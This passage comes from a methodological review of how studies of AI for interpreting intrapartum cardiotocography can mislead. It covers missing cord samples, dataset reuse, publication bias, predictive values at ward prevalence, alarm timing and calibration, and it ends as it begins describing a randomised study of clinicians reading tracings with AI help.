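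Even if the 0.99 is correct, it shows how well a model can identify the type of birth. It does not support the paper's suggestion that machine learning can objectively determine when a caesarean is necessary. The paper's reported sensitivity of 94% also conflicts with its F-score of 100%, because the F-score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and can reach 100% only if both do.

No analysis of past births can fully solve this problem, because nobody knows what would have happened without the intervention. If studies report results separately by type of birth and by how long before birth the program raised its alarm, readers can at least see where rescued babies might have affected the figures.

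### Babies without a cord sample

A study that uses cord pH as its reference standard usually has to leave out babies without a sample. This causes little bias if samples are missing at random. But in hospitals that do not sample every baby, staff are probably more likely to take blood when the tracing worried them, and programs often flag the same tracings.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 babies have acidaemia. A program flags 30 of them and 95 of the other 950, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%. Staff take cord blood from 80% of the babies whom the program would flag and 20% of the rest:

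| | Acidaemia | No acidaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a sample | 24 | 76 |
| Not flagged, with a sample | 4 | 171 |

Among the babies with samples, sensitivity rises to 86% and specificity falls to 69%, because this analysis leaves out most of the babies the program missed and most of those it correctly left unflagged.

Samples may also be missing because staff were busy resuscitating the baby. The study then loses some of its sickest babies, whose tracings may have been the most clearly abnormal, and measured sensitivity could fall. The direction of the bias depends on why samples are missing, so researchers should report how babies with and without samples differed. The Czech collection cannot be used for this comparison because every baby in it has a pH measurement.

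A definition that combines several outcomes lets researchers keep more babies in the analysis. But a baby with no cord sample, a good Apgar score and no other problem will count as unaffected, even if the unmeasured cord pH was very low.

### Testing the model in other hospitals

Most developers test a model on births from the hospital that supplied the training data. The resulting accuracy estimate can be fair for that hospital but is often too high for others, because the model may have learned local features such as the type of monitor or how quickly staff operate. External validation can show whether this has happened.

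Performance sometimes drops when a model is tested on new data. CTG-net's AUC was 0.73 in its own hospital's data, 0.71 on later births there and 0.68 on 78 Czech recordings, which were too few to show that the last drop was real. The model by Park and colleagues still performed well in three new hospitals, but its task was to match obstetricians' readings. Many and Many cite low reproducibility across centres as one reason AI for CTG has not entered routine practice.

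Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest external tests against babies' outcomes in *Explainable AI–Enabled Prediction of Intrapartum Fetal Asphyxia*. They trained a model on labours at an Australian tertiary hospital, using both features that clinicians helped to design and features that a deep network extracted. They then tested it at two other hospitals, following a protocol they had written in advance.

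| Hospital | Years | Labours | Babies with asphyxia | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tertiary hospital (training) | 2010–2021 | 36,792 | 3.3% | 0.76 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.80) |
| Australian community hospital | 2010–2021 | 15,413 | 3.2% | Within 0.73–0.83 |
| European university hospital | 2010–2012 | 552 | 7.1% | Within 0.73–0.83 |

A baby counted as having asphyxia if it had any of the following: HIE, stillbirth, cooling treatment to protect the brain, a low Apgar score, prolonged resuscitation or a cord pH below 7.00. An expert panel agreed on this definition through repeated rounds of voting. The study included single babies born at 36 weeks or later with at least 15 minutes of readable tracing in the last hour. The 15-minute minimum is lenient, so the sample should be closer to ordinary practice than one limited to clean recordings.

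At the training hospital, the model had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 74.2%. The AUC's interval is about as wide as 190 affected babies would produce, but the whole group had about 1,200 affected babies, so the researchers probably calculated the AUC on births they held back from training. Karmakar and colleagues give the external AUCs only as a range, not for each hospital. Even the bottom of that range is close to the original 0.76, which is good evidence that the model did not depend on one hospital's practices.

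The European test adds less evidence than the Australian one. Its size, dates and setting match the Czech collection, so it almost certainly used the same 552 births. Only about 39 of those babies met the definition of asphyxia, so chance could shift the AUC by about 0.08 in either direction. None of the babies in that collection had HIE, so "asphyxia" there must mean a very low pH or one of the milder outcomes in the definition.

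Karmakar and colleagues also compared the model with clinicians' judgement. At the clinicians' specificity of 78.5%, the model's sensitivity was 60.2%, compared with 35.8% for the clinicians. If "judgement" means what staff decided at the time, this comparison leaves out the babies whom staff recognised and rescued, and the true gap is probably smaller. The model also detected 83.9% of babies with a pH below 7.15, but without the matching specificity, the number of false alarms is unknown.

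### The checklists reviewers use

QUADAS-2 (2011) is the usual checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers use it to judge how researchers selected patients, how they did the test, what they used as the reference standard, and whether every patient received both the test and the reference standard at suitable times. PROBAST (2019) is for models that estimate the probability of an outcome, and it covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

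The 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, has 16 questions on how developers built a model and 18 on how they tested it. The table matches the faults above with questions from QUADAS-2 and the testing part of PROBAST+AI.

| Fault | QUADAS-2 question | PROBAST+AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases and clear controls | Did researchers avoid a case-control design? | Do the births represent the intended population? |
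| Poor tracings left out | Did researchers avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Do the births represent the intended population? |
| Synthetic babies in the test set | None | Was the test set free of corrections for imbalance? |
| Other leakage | None | Is there evidence that researchers prevented leakage? |
| Threshold chosen on the test data | Did researchers fix the threshold in advance? | None specifically |
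| Staff act before the birth | Was the interval between test and reference standard appropriate? | Was the interval between predictors and outcome appropriate? |
| No cord sample | Did all patients have a reference standard and enter the analysis? | Did researchers handle missing data appropriately? |

Neither checklist fully covers AI for CTG. QUADAS-2 predates most of the deep-learning studies and has no question about leakage. The questions about timing deal only indirectly with rescued babies. Reviewers could use PROBAST+AI and add their own questions about thresholds and interventions. A study without external validation can still have a low risk of bias if its results fairly estimate accuracy at the hospital it describes. Reviewers judge separately whether those results apply to the hospitals they care about.

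*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that under PROBAST+AI, a high risk of bias in one area makes the overall rating high. A high rating therefore does not indicate the size or direction of the bias. Moons and colleagues report that earlier reviews rated most AI prediction models at high risk, often because of small samples, poor handling of missing data or failure to address overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

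Poor reporting makes these ratings harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues used the older PROBAST for their review of pre-eclampsia models because many of the studies did not describe their safeguards against leakage. They argued that ratings from the newer tool would mostly have reflected missing information rather than proven bias.

### Why pooling does not remove a shared bias

Each study's result is roughly the true value, plus any bias it shares with the other studies, plus its own random error. Averaging many results tends to cancel out the random errors but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Adding more studies with the same fault therefore narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. I² may also be low, because studies with the same bias can agree closely.

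Seven of the eleven preterm birth studies that Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt had reported an AUC, with an average of 0.95. When the oversampling was done correctly, the same seven methods averaged 0.55. No weighting of the published results could have given a pooled AUC near 0.55, since the lowest of them was 0.89.

Biases in opposite directions might partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. In CTG studies, for example, rescued babies can lower measured accuracy, while excluding difficult births raises it. It is safer to pool the studies without serious faults separately and see how much the result changes, although this may leave very few studies. Of the 24 preterm birth studies, Vandewiele and colleagues found only three with a sound method of evaluation.

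## How do small samples, shared data and unpublished results distort the pooled figure?

A pooled figure can mislead even when every study in it is well designed. Many tests of CTG software include few affected babies, several use data from the same births, and nobody knows how many disappointing results have gone unpublished.

### Precision depends on the number of affected babies

Sensitivity is calculated only from affected babies, so adding healthy babies doesn't make it more precise. If a developer sets aside a fifth of the Czech CTU-UHB collection for testing, the test set will have about 110 births, roughly 21 of them with a pH below 7.15. A model that flags 17 of those 21 has a sensitivity of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 92% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts). If it leaves 72 of the other 89 babies unflagged, its specificity is also 81%, but the interval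 is narrower, from 72% to 88%.

A stricter definition of acidaemia leaves fewer cases, which makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. The same test set would have about nine babies with a pH below 7.05, and a model that flagged seven of them would have a sensitivity of 78%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 94%.

Large cohorts can also contain few affected babies. Varisco and colleagues include a study by Cahill and colleagues of 8,580 births, in which only 149 babies counted as affected. A model that flagged 119 of those 149 would have a sensitivity of 80%, with an interval from 73% to 86%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would require about 246 affected babies. In the births used for *DeepCTG 2.0*, 1.7% of babies had a pH below 7.05. At that rate, a study would need nearly 15,000 births to include 246 affected babies.

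Small samples alone do not bias sensitivity upwards or downwards, so the errors tend to cancel out across many independent studies. The errors no longer cancel out this way if the studies use data from the same births, or if those with more favourable results are more likely to be published.

### Counting the same births more than once

Of the 38 studies that Salih and colleagues reviewed, 18 used the UCI recordings and 10 used the Czech ones. Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and Ceccaldi (2022) link a surge of papers to the 2014 release of the Czech collection and to larger hospital cohorts. Free data let more teams take part, but another paper on the same births adds much less information than a paper on new births.

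In the simplest case, nine papers each report that a model detected 17 of the same 21 affected babies. On the logit scale used for pooling, one such result has a standard error of 0.56, which gives an interval from 59% to 93%. A meta-analysis that treats the nine results as independent wrongly divides the standard error by 3 (√9), which narrows the interval to between 75% and 86%.

Real papers use different models and often different test splits, so their errors are similar but not identical. If each result has variance v and the errors of any two have correlation r, then for k results:

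variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If nine results have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard error of the pooled figure is about three-quarters of a single study's. An analysis that assumed the results were independent would put it at one-third, less than half the correct value.

Reuse also gives one hospital too much influence on the average. If nine papers using one hospital's collection each report a sensitivity of 90%, and a tenth using another hospital's collection reports 60%, the plain average is 87%. Counting each collection once gives 75%.

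Shared data also makes the variation between papers hard to interpret. *Smart Pregnancy*, a scoping review of AI in maternity care, lists three papers from 2019 that each used 552 recordings and reported sensitivities of 77.4%, 98.2% and 99.3%. Salih and colleagues identify the data in all three as the Czech collection. Because the hospital is the same, the differences must come from the models, the definitions and the way the developers ran their tests. A prediction interval calculated from such papers would show how much results vary between developers, but not how any one model would perform at another hospital.

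Overlap between studies' data can be hard to spot. One study in Salih's review, by Petrozziello and colleagues, combined the Czech recordings with births from Oxford and a database from a 2017 workshop. The European births in the external test by Karmakar and colleagues were almost certainly the same Czech births. Reviewers therefore need to compare hospitals, years and numbers of births as well as dataset names.

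### Ways to handle shared data

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to keep one result per dataset, chosen by a rule they set before seeing the results. D'Alberti, Patey and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*. They kept the most relevant paper, or the one with the largest cohort, when a research group had published several on the same fetuses and the same heart defects.

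The review also kept only one model from each study, the one with the highest specificity, because screening programmes aim to keep false alarms low. That reason is clinically sensible, but choosing models this way tends to raise the pooled specificity. It would be safer to use the model that the developers had named as their main one before testing.

Reviewers who want to use every result can fit a multilevel model, which separates the variation between datasets from the variation between papers on the same dataset. A tenth paper on the Czech births then adds little to the precision of the average. But such a model needs a reasonable number of datasets, and most of the studies in Salih's review used one of the same two datasets.

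A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different choices, can show how much the overlap matters. D'Alberti and colleagues left out one study at a time. That check is too weak when many studies share data, because removing one of nine papers on the same births leaves the other eight. Leaving out a whole dataset at a time is a better test. Reviewers can also run the analysis with the lowest result from each dataset and then with the highest. For the three Czech papers from 2019, they would enter 77.4% in the first run and 99.3% in the second, for the same births.

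### Reporting the best of many models

Developers often try several kinds of model on the same recordings. Salih and colleagues list four from a 2019 paper by Cömert and colleagues, all tested on the Czech collection:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.4% | 93.9% |
| Neural network | 66.1% | 83.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 55.9% | 74.8% |
| Decision tree | 52.3% | 92.3% |

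The average sensitivity is 63%, but *Smart Pregnancy*'s entry for the paper gives only the support vector machine's 77.4%. Cömert and colleagues had published the weaker results, so in this case the selection happened in the review. This does little harm in a descriptive table, but a meta-analysis built from such entries would pool only each paper's best result.

When several results are compared, part of the best one's lead is usually luck, especially in small samples, as it is for an alarm threshold picked on the test data. Suppose ten teams each test a model with a true sensitivity of 70% on their own 21 affected babies, and only the team with the best result publishes. The published sensitivity will average about 85%, or about 75% if each team has 210 affected babies. If the ten models were tested on the same babies, the best result would exceed 70% by less on average, because the models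 tend to miss the same cases.

### Results that never appear

Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. A team whose CTG model fails at a second hospital may go back to improving it instead of writing up the failure. A company may test its product on a hospital's past births and keep the results private. Journals may have little interest in a new model that does no better than earlier ones on a public dataset.

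These routes are plausible, but there is little direct evidence about accuracy studies of any kind. In *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005) point out that such studies usually have no null hypothesis or P-value, so statistical significance is unlikely to decide what gets published. In *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014) cite two attempts to measure the problem. Korevaar and colleagues compared registered accuracy studies with later publications and found that many were unpublished or selectively reported, but their sample was too small for firm conclusions. Brazzelli and colleagues followed conference abstracts about stroke tests and found no sign of publication bias after the abstracts had been accepted.

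The effect on a pooled figure depends on which results go missing. Deeks and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 20 published studies in which thresholds and accuracy varied, then suppressed weaker studies until half of all those conducted were missing:

| Studies most likely to be missing | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None missing | 87% | 86% |
| Those with low sensitivity | 94% | 75% |
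| Those with low specificity | 75% | 94% |
| Those with a low AUC | 90% | 88% |

When studies with low sensitivity were missing, pooled sensitivity rose by 7 percentage points and pooled specificity fell by 11, but the summary ROC curve hardly changed. Most of the remaining studies had used low alarm thresholds.

Publication bias in CTG studies does not necessarily raise both pooled sensitivity and pooled specificity. Many developers report overall accuracy, which depends mostly on specificity when few babies are affected. If high accuracy helps a paper get published, pooled specificity could be too high and pooled sensitivity too low.

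### How Deeks' test works

Reviewers cannot see unpublished studies, so they look for indirect evidence of them by checking whether small studies report better results than large ones. The usual reasoning is that researchers publish a large study whatever it finds but may abandon a small one with a poor result.

Deeks' test begins by combining each study's four counts into a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), the odds of a flag for an affected baby divided by the odds for an unaffected one:

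DOR = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

In the Czech test set, the AI flagged 17 of the 21 affected babies and missed 4. It also flagged 17 of the 89 unaffected babies and left 72 unflagged. The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is therefore (17 × 72) / (17 × 4) = 18, compared with 1 for a useless test. The reviewer then takes the natural logarithm of the DOR, which here is 2.89.

The next step is to calculate the effective sample size (ESS) from the numbers of affected babies (n₁) and unaffected babies (n₂):

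ESS = 4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

The 110 Czech births have an effective size of 68, so they are about as informative as 34 affected and 34 unaffected babies. The 27,662 births behind *DeepCTG 2.0* have an effective size of about 1,825, because only 464 of the babies were affected.

The reviewer then plots each study's log DOR against 1/√ESS, which is larger for smaller studies, and fits a straight line, weighting each study by its ESS. The line should be roughly flat if accuracy is unrelated to study size, but it slopes if small studies report higher accuracy. The P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep. Deeks and colleagues treat a P-value below 0.10 as significant, while many reviewers use 0.05.

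### Why the ordinary funnel tests mislead

The Egger and Begg tests, which reviewers of treatment trials often use, compare each result with its standard error or variance instead of its effective sample size. For the log DOR, the standard error is:

SE = √(1/TP + 1/FN + 1/FP + 1/TN)

The standard error of the log diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) depends on accuracy as well as sample size. Suppose two studies each have 100 affected and 100 unaffected babies. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the DOR is 16 and the standard error is 0.35. If both are 95%, the DOR is 361 and the standard error is 0.65, because there are fewer errors. The study of the more accurate program looks less precise, although both studies are the same size. This pattern can produce a positive result on Egger's test even when there is no publication bias.

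In simulations by Deeks and colleagues, false alarms about publication bias were most common when few people had the condition. With 5% affected and a diagnostic odds ratio of 231, Egger's test was significant in 34% of meta-analyses that had no bias, and Deeks' test in 4%. A rate of about 5% would be expected by chance. Many CTG studies have an even lower share of affected babies.

The same problem occurs in real data. For 14 studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, Egger's test gave P = 0.006 and Deeks' test gave P = 0.89. Much of the difference came from two studies that had found a specificity of 100%. Van Enst and colleagues applied the tests to 92 published meta-analyses and found that Egger's and Deeks' tests agreed on significance in 66% of them, no more than expected by chance. Of the 47 reviews in their sample that had investigated publication bias, only 12 had used Deeks'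 test.

### Why a non-significant result is weak reassurance

Deeks' test can easily miss real bias. When accuracy varies between studies for other reasons, the scatter hides any relationship between accuracy and sample size. Deeks and colleagues found that the power of every test they tried fell quickly as this variation grew, even with 20 studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence models for imaging detection of hepatic steatosis*, a meta-analysis of AI for detecting fatty liver, pooled 19 studies and reported that a P value of 0.55 suggested no small-study effects. But I² was above 99.9% for both sensitivity and specificity, so the test had little chance of detecting any.

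A significant result does not prove publication bias either. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) warn that an asymmetrical funnel plot has other possible causes. Large studies may, for example, rely on lower-quality routine records or include a different mix of patients. *Artificial intelligence-based models in predicting acute exacerbations and diagnosing pediatric asthma* reports P < 0.001 on Deeks' test for models checked on data from their own development setting, and appropriately describes this as possible publication bias or small-study effects. It omits the test for a second outcome because that outcome had fewer than ten studies.

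Shared data also limit this test for CTG. Papers that evaluate models on all 552 Czech births with the same pH cut-off have the same effective sample size, so the test cannot compare small studies with large ones, however many poor results have gone unpublished. If the cut-offs differ, the same births give different effective sample sizes, about 359 for a pH of 7.15 or lower and 162 for a pH below 7.05, so papers using the lower cut-off would look like smaller studies. If models detect the sicker babies more easily, the regression line will slope even if every result has been published.

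### What the CTG reviews found

Campanile and colleagues tested for publication bias in their review of randomised trials and found no significant evidence of it (P = 0.84 for Begg's test and P = 0.80 for Egger's). These tests are better suited to trials, but the review had only three. Begg's test checks whether ranking the trials by result gives the same order as ranking them by variance. With three trials, even a perfect match happens by chance one time in six, so the test could not have reached significance whatever the trials had found.

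The abstract of Balayla and Shrem's review mentions checks for risk of bias and heterogeneity but gives no result for publication bias. The reviews by Salih, Al-yousif, Varisco and their respective colleagues did not pool diagnostic accuracy, so they had no pooled estimate to check. There appears to be no published result of Deeks' test for publication bias for AI reading of tracings in labour.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect publication bias in this field, but nobody has demonstrated it. The reuse of data, by contrast, is documented, because readers can count the papers that used each collection. To demonstrate publication bias, someone would have to find unpublished results from tests of CTG models and compare them with the published ones. Van Enst and colleagues recommend registering accuracy studies in advance, which would make that comparison possible. However, most tests of CTG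 models use past records, and they acknowledge that registration is harder to apply to such studies.

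## How many alarms would be right on a labour ward?

The chance that a baby is in trouble when the monitor sounds an alarm depends on how common the condition is among the women on the ward, as well as on the alarm's sensitivity and specificity. A midwife therefore could not work out that chance from pooled sensitivity and specificity alone, even if both figures were exactly right.

### From sensitivity and specificity to predictive values

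The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged babies who are affected. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged babies who are unaffected. If π is the share of all babies who are affected, a program used in N labours raises N × π × sensitivity correct alarms and N × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms removes N:

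PPV = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

The same reasoning for the babies without an alarm gives:

NPV = (1 − π) × specificity / ((1 − π) × specificity + π × (1 − sensitivity))

Suppose 1% of babies in 10,000 labours have acidaemia and a program is 80% sensitive and 80% specific. It finds 80 of the 100 affected babies and misses 20. It also flags a fifth of the 9,900 unaffected babies, causing 1,980 false alarms. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are right, a PPV of about 4%.

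The table repeats the calculation for HIE and for a sample in which half the babies are affected. It uses HIE frequencies of 1.5 per 1,000 live births in high-income countries and 14.9 per 1,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, taken from *Developmental profiles of infants with hypoxic ischaemic encephalopathy at a tertiary hospital*.

| 10,000 labours | Affected | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
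|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidaemia, 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,980 | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| HIE, high-income countries | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1,997 | 0.6% | 99.96% |
| HIE, sub-Saharan Africa | 149 | 119 | 30 | 1,970 | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| Half affected | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

The program is equally accurate in every row, yet its PPV ranges from 0.6% to 80%. The PPVs in the HIE rows may be too high, because developers have mostly tested their models on acidaemia and a model could be worse at finding babies with HIE.

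Tests of models and of human readers often use samples in which half the babies are affected. Breda and colleagues, for example, tested their network on 50 births balanced between affected and unaffected babies. A PPV from such a sample should not be applied to a ward.

Odds make the effect of frequency easier to see. For this program, sensitivity / (1 − specificity) is 4, so an alarm makes the odds that a baby is affected four times as high. In the sample where half the babies are affected, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. On the ward, they go from 1:99 to 4:99, which is 3.9%.

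Even if sensitivity were 100% and the program found all 100 babies with acidaemia, its PPV would rise only to 4.8%. At a sensitivity of 80%, specificity would have to reach 99.2% for half the alarms to be right.

The high NPV is less reassuring than it looks, because a program that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 99%. Babies with acidaemia can have normal tracings. Varisco and colleagues describe a study by Bruno and colleagues of 4,274 births in which 13 of the 42 babies with acidaemia had a Category I tracing in the last half hour.

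### A cohort with the natural frequency

*A prospective cohort study of fetal heart rate monitoring* (Cahill, Tuuli and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,580 consecutive women who gave birth at term between 2010 and 2015. Of their babies, 149 (1.7%) had a cord pH of 7.10 or lower. People, not software, read the last two hours of each tracing in ten-minute segments, so the study provides a historical benchmark for AI but does not test it.

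The best predictor was total deceleration area, which combines how deep, long and frequent the decelerations are. A model that combined it with first births, diabetes and the mother's age had an AUC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.80). Varisco and colleagues report a sensitivity of 73.5%, a specificity of 67.2% and a PPV, which they call precision, of 4.0%. At those rates, the model would have found about 110 affected babies and raised nearly 2,800 false alarms, or about 25 for each correct one, almost the same ratio as in the invented example.

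Adding a fast baseline heart rate to the model raised specificity to 76.2% but lowered sensitivity to 66.0%, and the PPV rose only to 5.0%. In an earlier study by the same group, a fast baseline alone had a specificity of 95.7%, but it identified just 14% of affected babies and had a PPV of 3.4%.

Higher PPVs usually come from groups with more affected babies. Varisco and colleagues describe a test of SisPorto combined with the fetal electrocardiogram in 148 births, seven of them with acidaemia. Sensitivity was 100%, specificity 94% and PPV 47%. If only 1% of babies had been affected, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of 14%. The sensitivity is also very uncertain because it is based on only seven cases. *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters* reports a PPV of 7.4% for ordinary CTG, but this figure does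 not come from an ordinary mix of labours either, because the study compared women with normal tracings with women who had operative births for suspected fetal distress.

### Testing the same baby for hours

The calculations so far treat each labour as one test. On a ward, a program checks the tracing repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. If errors were independent, a program that checked every 15 minutes for eight hours, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, would raise at least one in 48% of healthy labours. To keep that figure at 20%, each check would need a specificity of 99.3%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a healthy baby's odd tracing may last for hours, so the percentage of healthy labours with a false alarm would rise more slowly.

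Studies that use only the end of the recording cannot count the alarms a program would have raised earlier. Fogelberg and colleagues, who analysed the last hour before most births, acknowledge that including earlier recordings might have lowered the specificity of every set of rules they tested.

Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Using Events in Fetal Heart Rate*, measured how alarms build up. They divided recordings of up to 12 hours from 40,976 births into 20-minute pieces. Software marked the accelerations, decelerations and contractions, and a random forest used these to classify each piece. The system recommended intervention only after five alerts in a row, which reduces the effect of noise but requires at least 1 hour 40 minutes of recording.

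| Group | Flagged by 3 hours before birth | Flagged by 40 minutes before birth | Actual caesarean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 26.9% | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| Acidosis without HIE | 34.2% | 48.3% | 37.6% |
| HIE | 47.4% | 61.8% | 54.9% |

Waiting raised the detection rate for HIE by 14 percentage points and the false alarm rate among healthy babies by 12. If the later rates applied to all births in the study, 10.5% of flagged babies would have acidosis or HIE, compared with 8.4% of all babies, so an alarm would change the odds very little.

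The PPV for HIE alone would be about 1.4%, which is probably an overestimate for an ordinary ward. The study included only births with a blood gas measurement, so about 9 babies in 1,000 had HIE. *Construction of a comprehensive fetal monitoring database* (Kearney, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 400 cases in 250,000 births in the larger database the study drew on. At that frequency, and with the same rate of false alarms, about one alarm in 400 would be for a baby with HIE.

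Vargas-Calixto and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag no more healthy babies than had been born by caesarean (38.9%), and concluded that it could detect more HIE without increasing unnecessary interventions. That comparison is too favourable to the system. Obstetricians also perform caesareans for reasons such as slow labour, so 38.9% is not the rate at which they wrongly suspected oxygen shortage. If they delivered every flagged baby by caesarean and still operated for the other reasons, the number of caesareans would rise.

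### Warnings that come too late

Raising the threshold or waiting for repeated alerts cuts false alarms but leaves less time to act. Varisco and colleagues describe a decision procedure that Clark and colleagues tested on past births. It allowed 30 minutes to evaluate an unclear tracing and another 30 to deliver the baby, so an alarm would have to come about an hour before the harm.

Many signs appear later than that or not at all. In a study by Elliott and colleagues, also described by Varisco and colleagues, software sorted the last three hours of tracings into five colours. Only 8.3% of the 60 babies with acidaemia and brain dysfunction reached red, the most serious category, and they spent an average of 5.2 minutes there. Furukawa and colleagues compared 132 babies with acidaemia and 1,498 others over the last five hours of labour, and found that total deceleration area differed significantly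 between the groups only in the last two hours.

*Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* shows how much sensitivity a model can lose when it makes its prediction earlier. The researchers rebuilt an existing neural network and trained it on the Czech recordings. With false alarms held at 20%, sensitivity was 51.5% using the whole last hour, 40.5% using the first 45 minutes of that hour, and 31.5% using the first 30. Flagging a fifth of babies at random would find 20% of the affected ones. The sensitivity figures are rough estimates because only 40 babies were affected.

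The researchers' own network reassessed the recording every five minutes as it grew longer. It reached a sensitivity of 65% at the same false alarm rate and raised its alarms an average of 45 minutes into the hour. That leaves about 15 minutes, which might be enough to speed up a birth that is already close but is short notice for a caesarean.

Vargas-Calixto and colleagues had more encouraging results on timing, since about three-quarters of the HIE cases their system detected were flagged at least three hours before birth. They think it reasonable to expect that a caesarean at that point would have helped some of the babies. A study of past births cannot confirm this, because nobody knows when each injury began.

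### Calibration and the choice of threshold

Many programs estimate each baby's risk, and a program is calibrated if its estimates match how often babies are affected. Of 1,000 babies with an estimated risk of 4%, about 40 should be affected. The AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every estimate would leave the ranking of the babies, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it would make a well-calibrated program badly calibrated.

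A model trained on a sample in which half the babies were affected will usually overstate the risk on a ward. If it gives a baby a risk of 80%, the tracing has raised the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. On a ward where 1% of babies are affected, the same fourfold increase raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, which is a risk of 3.9%. Developers can make this correction for any frequency, but it works only if affected babies have similar tracings in the sample and on the ward, and unaffected babies do too. A hospital would have to check that on its own births.

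Park and colleagues published a calibration plot for their South Korean model and reported that its predictions matched the actual distribution of abnormal cases. They compared the predictions with obstetricians' readings of short segments, so the plot does not show whether babies given a 10% risk have a 10% chance of acidaemia. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common abnormal segments are because the curve plots PPV against sensitivity. The area was between 0.55 and 0.62 in the three outside hospitals. Random scores would give an area of roughly 0.16, the share of recorded time that was abnormal.

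If the predicted risks are calibrated, a hospital can set its alarm threshold by deciding how many unnecessary checks it would accept to find one affected baby. If staff would accept up to 24, they should check every baby whose risk is at least 1 in 25, or 4%. The PPV of all the alarms will then be above 4%, because most flagged babies will have a risk above 4%.

A pooled sensitivity and specificity cannot provide such a threshold, because it averages programs with different scores and cut-offs. Nor does it show how many missed babies a hospital should trade for fewer false alarms. The Swedish data collected by Fogelberg and colleagues show how steep that trade can be. They did not report predictive values, because a third of their babies had acidaemia by design, but their sensitivities and specificities can be applied to 10,000 labours with 100 affected babies:

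| What counts as an alarm | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGO "pathological" | 51 | 49 | 733 | 6.5% |
| Fogelberg's new rules | 86 | 14 | 2,188 | 3.8% |
| NICE "pathological" | 87 | 13 | 2,911 | 2.9% |
| FIGO "suspicious" or "pathological" | 93 | 7 | 6,306 | 1.5% |

The rule with the highest PPV misses almost half the affected babies. Using NICE's "pathological" category instead of FIGO's adds about 60 false alarms for each extra baby found. The false alarm counts are rough, because the study left out the babies in between and staff probably rescued some of the flagged babies.

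### When a low predictive value is acceptable

Varisco and colleagues argue that a PPV as low as Cahill's limits a model's clinical use, because staff might hasten the delivery of many healthy babies and perform unnecessary caesareans. This assumes that an alarm leads to delivery, but Fogelberg and colleagues reply that it often need not. Staff can turn the mother on her side, reduce or stop the drugs that strengthen contractions, ask a more experienced colleague, or test blood from the baby's scalp. If the tracing returns to normal, they usually need only keep watching it. Finding one more baby in danger could justify 60 extra position changes, but not 60 extra caesareans.

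The value of an alarm depends partly on how well the follow-up check can tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose the check confirms 90% of affected babies and clears 90% of unaffected ones. Of the 2,060 babies flagged in the first example, 270 would still cause concern after the check, and 72 of those would have acidaemia. The PPV would rise from 4% to 27%, but eight affected babies would be wrongly cleared. This works only if the check and the program make different mistakes. A colleague who reads the same tracing may be misled by the same pattern. A scalp blood sample gives separate information, but taking it is invasive and uses some of the remaining time.

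Staff also have to keep responding to alarms. A hospital with 4,000 births a year would have about 820 flagged labours, more than two a day, only 32 of them with acidaemia. *SigmaMedStat* (2026), a paper on alarms in intensive care, cites studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms were false, and describes how nurses with alarm fatigue respond late or switch alarms off. In the first example, 96% of alarms are false, which is within that range, though labour wards may differ from intensive care.

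The check must also not lead to an operation too often, and only trials can measure how often it does. If one false alarm in 20 led to a caesarean, 10,000 labours would include 99 unnecessary operations, more than the 80 babies with acidaemia whom the program found.

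## Do clinicians read tracings better with AI's help?

On a labour ward, a program's output would normally go to a midwife or doctor, who decides what to do. A program that is accurate on stored recordings can therefore make little difference if they ignore its advice or follow it at the wrong moments. *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stored tracings.

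### A randomised test with 211 clinicians

Between January 2024 and March 2025, 54 midwives, 74 obstetricians and 83 trainee doctors from 23 countries read tracings on a website. The researchers had drawn 100 vaginal births at random from the Czech CTU-UHB collection, 50 with a cord pH below 7.15. For each birth, participants saw the last 45 minutes of the tracing and the baby's sex, gestational age and birth weight, then judged whether the pH was below 7.15. The website showed a program's analysis alongside two thirds of the tracings, chosen at random for each participant.

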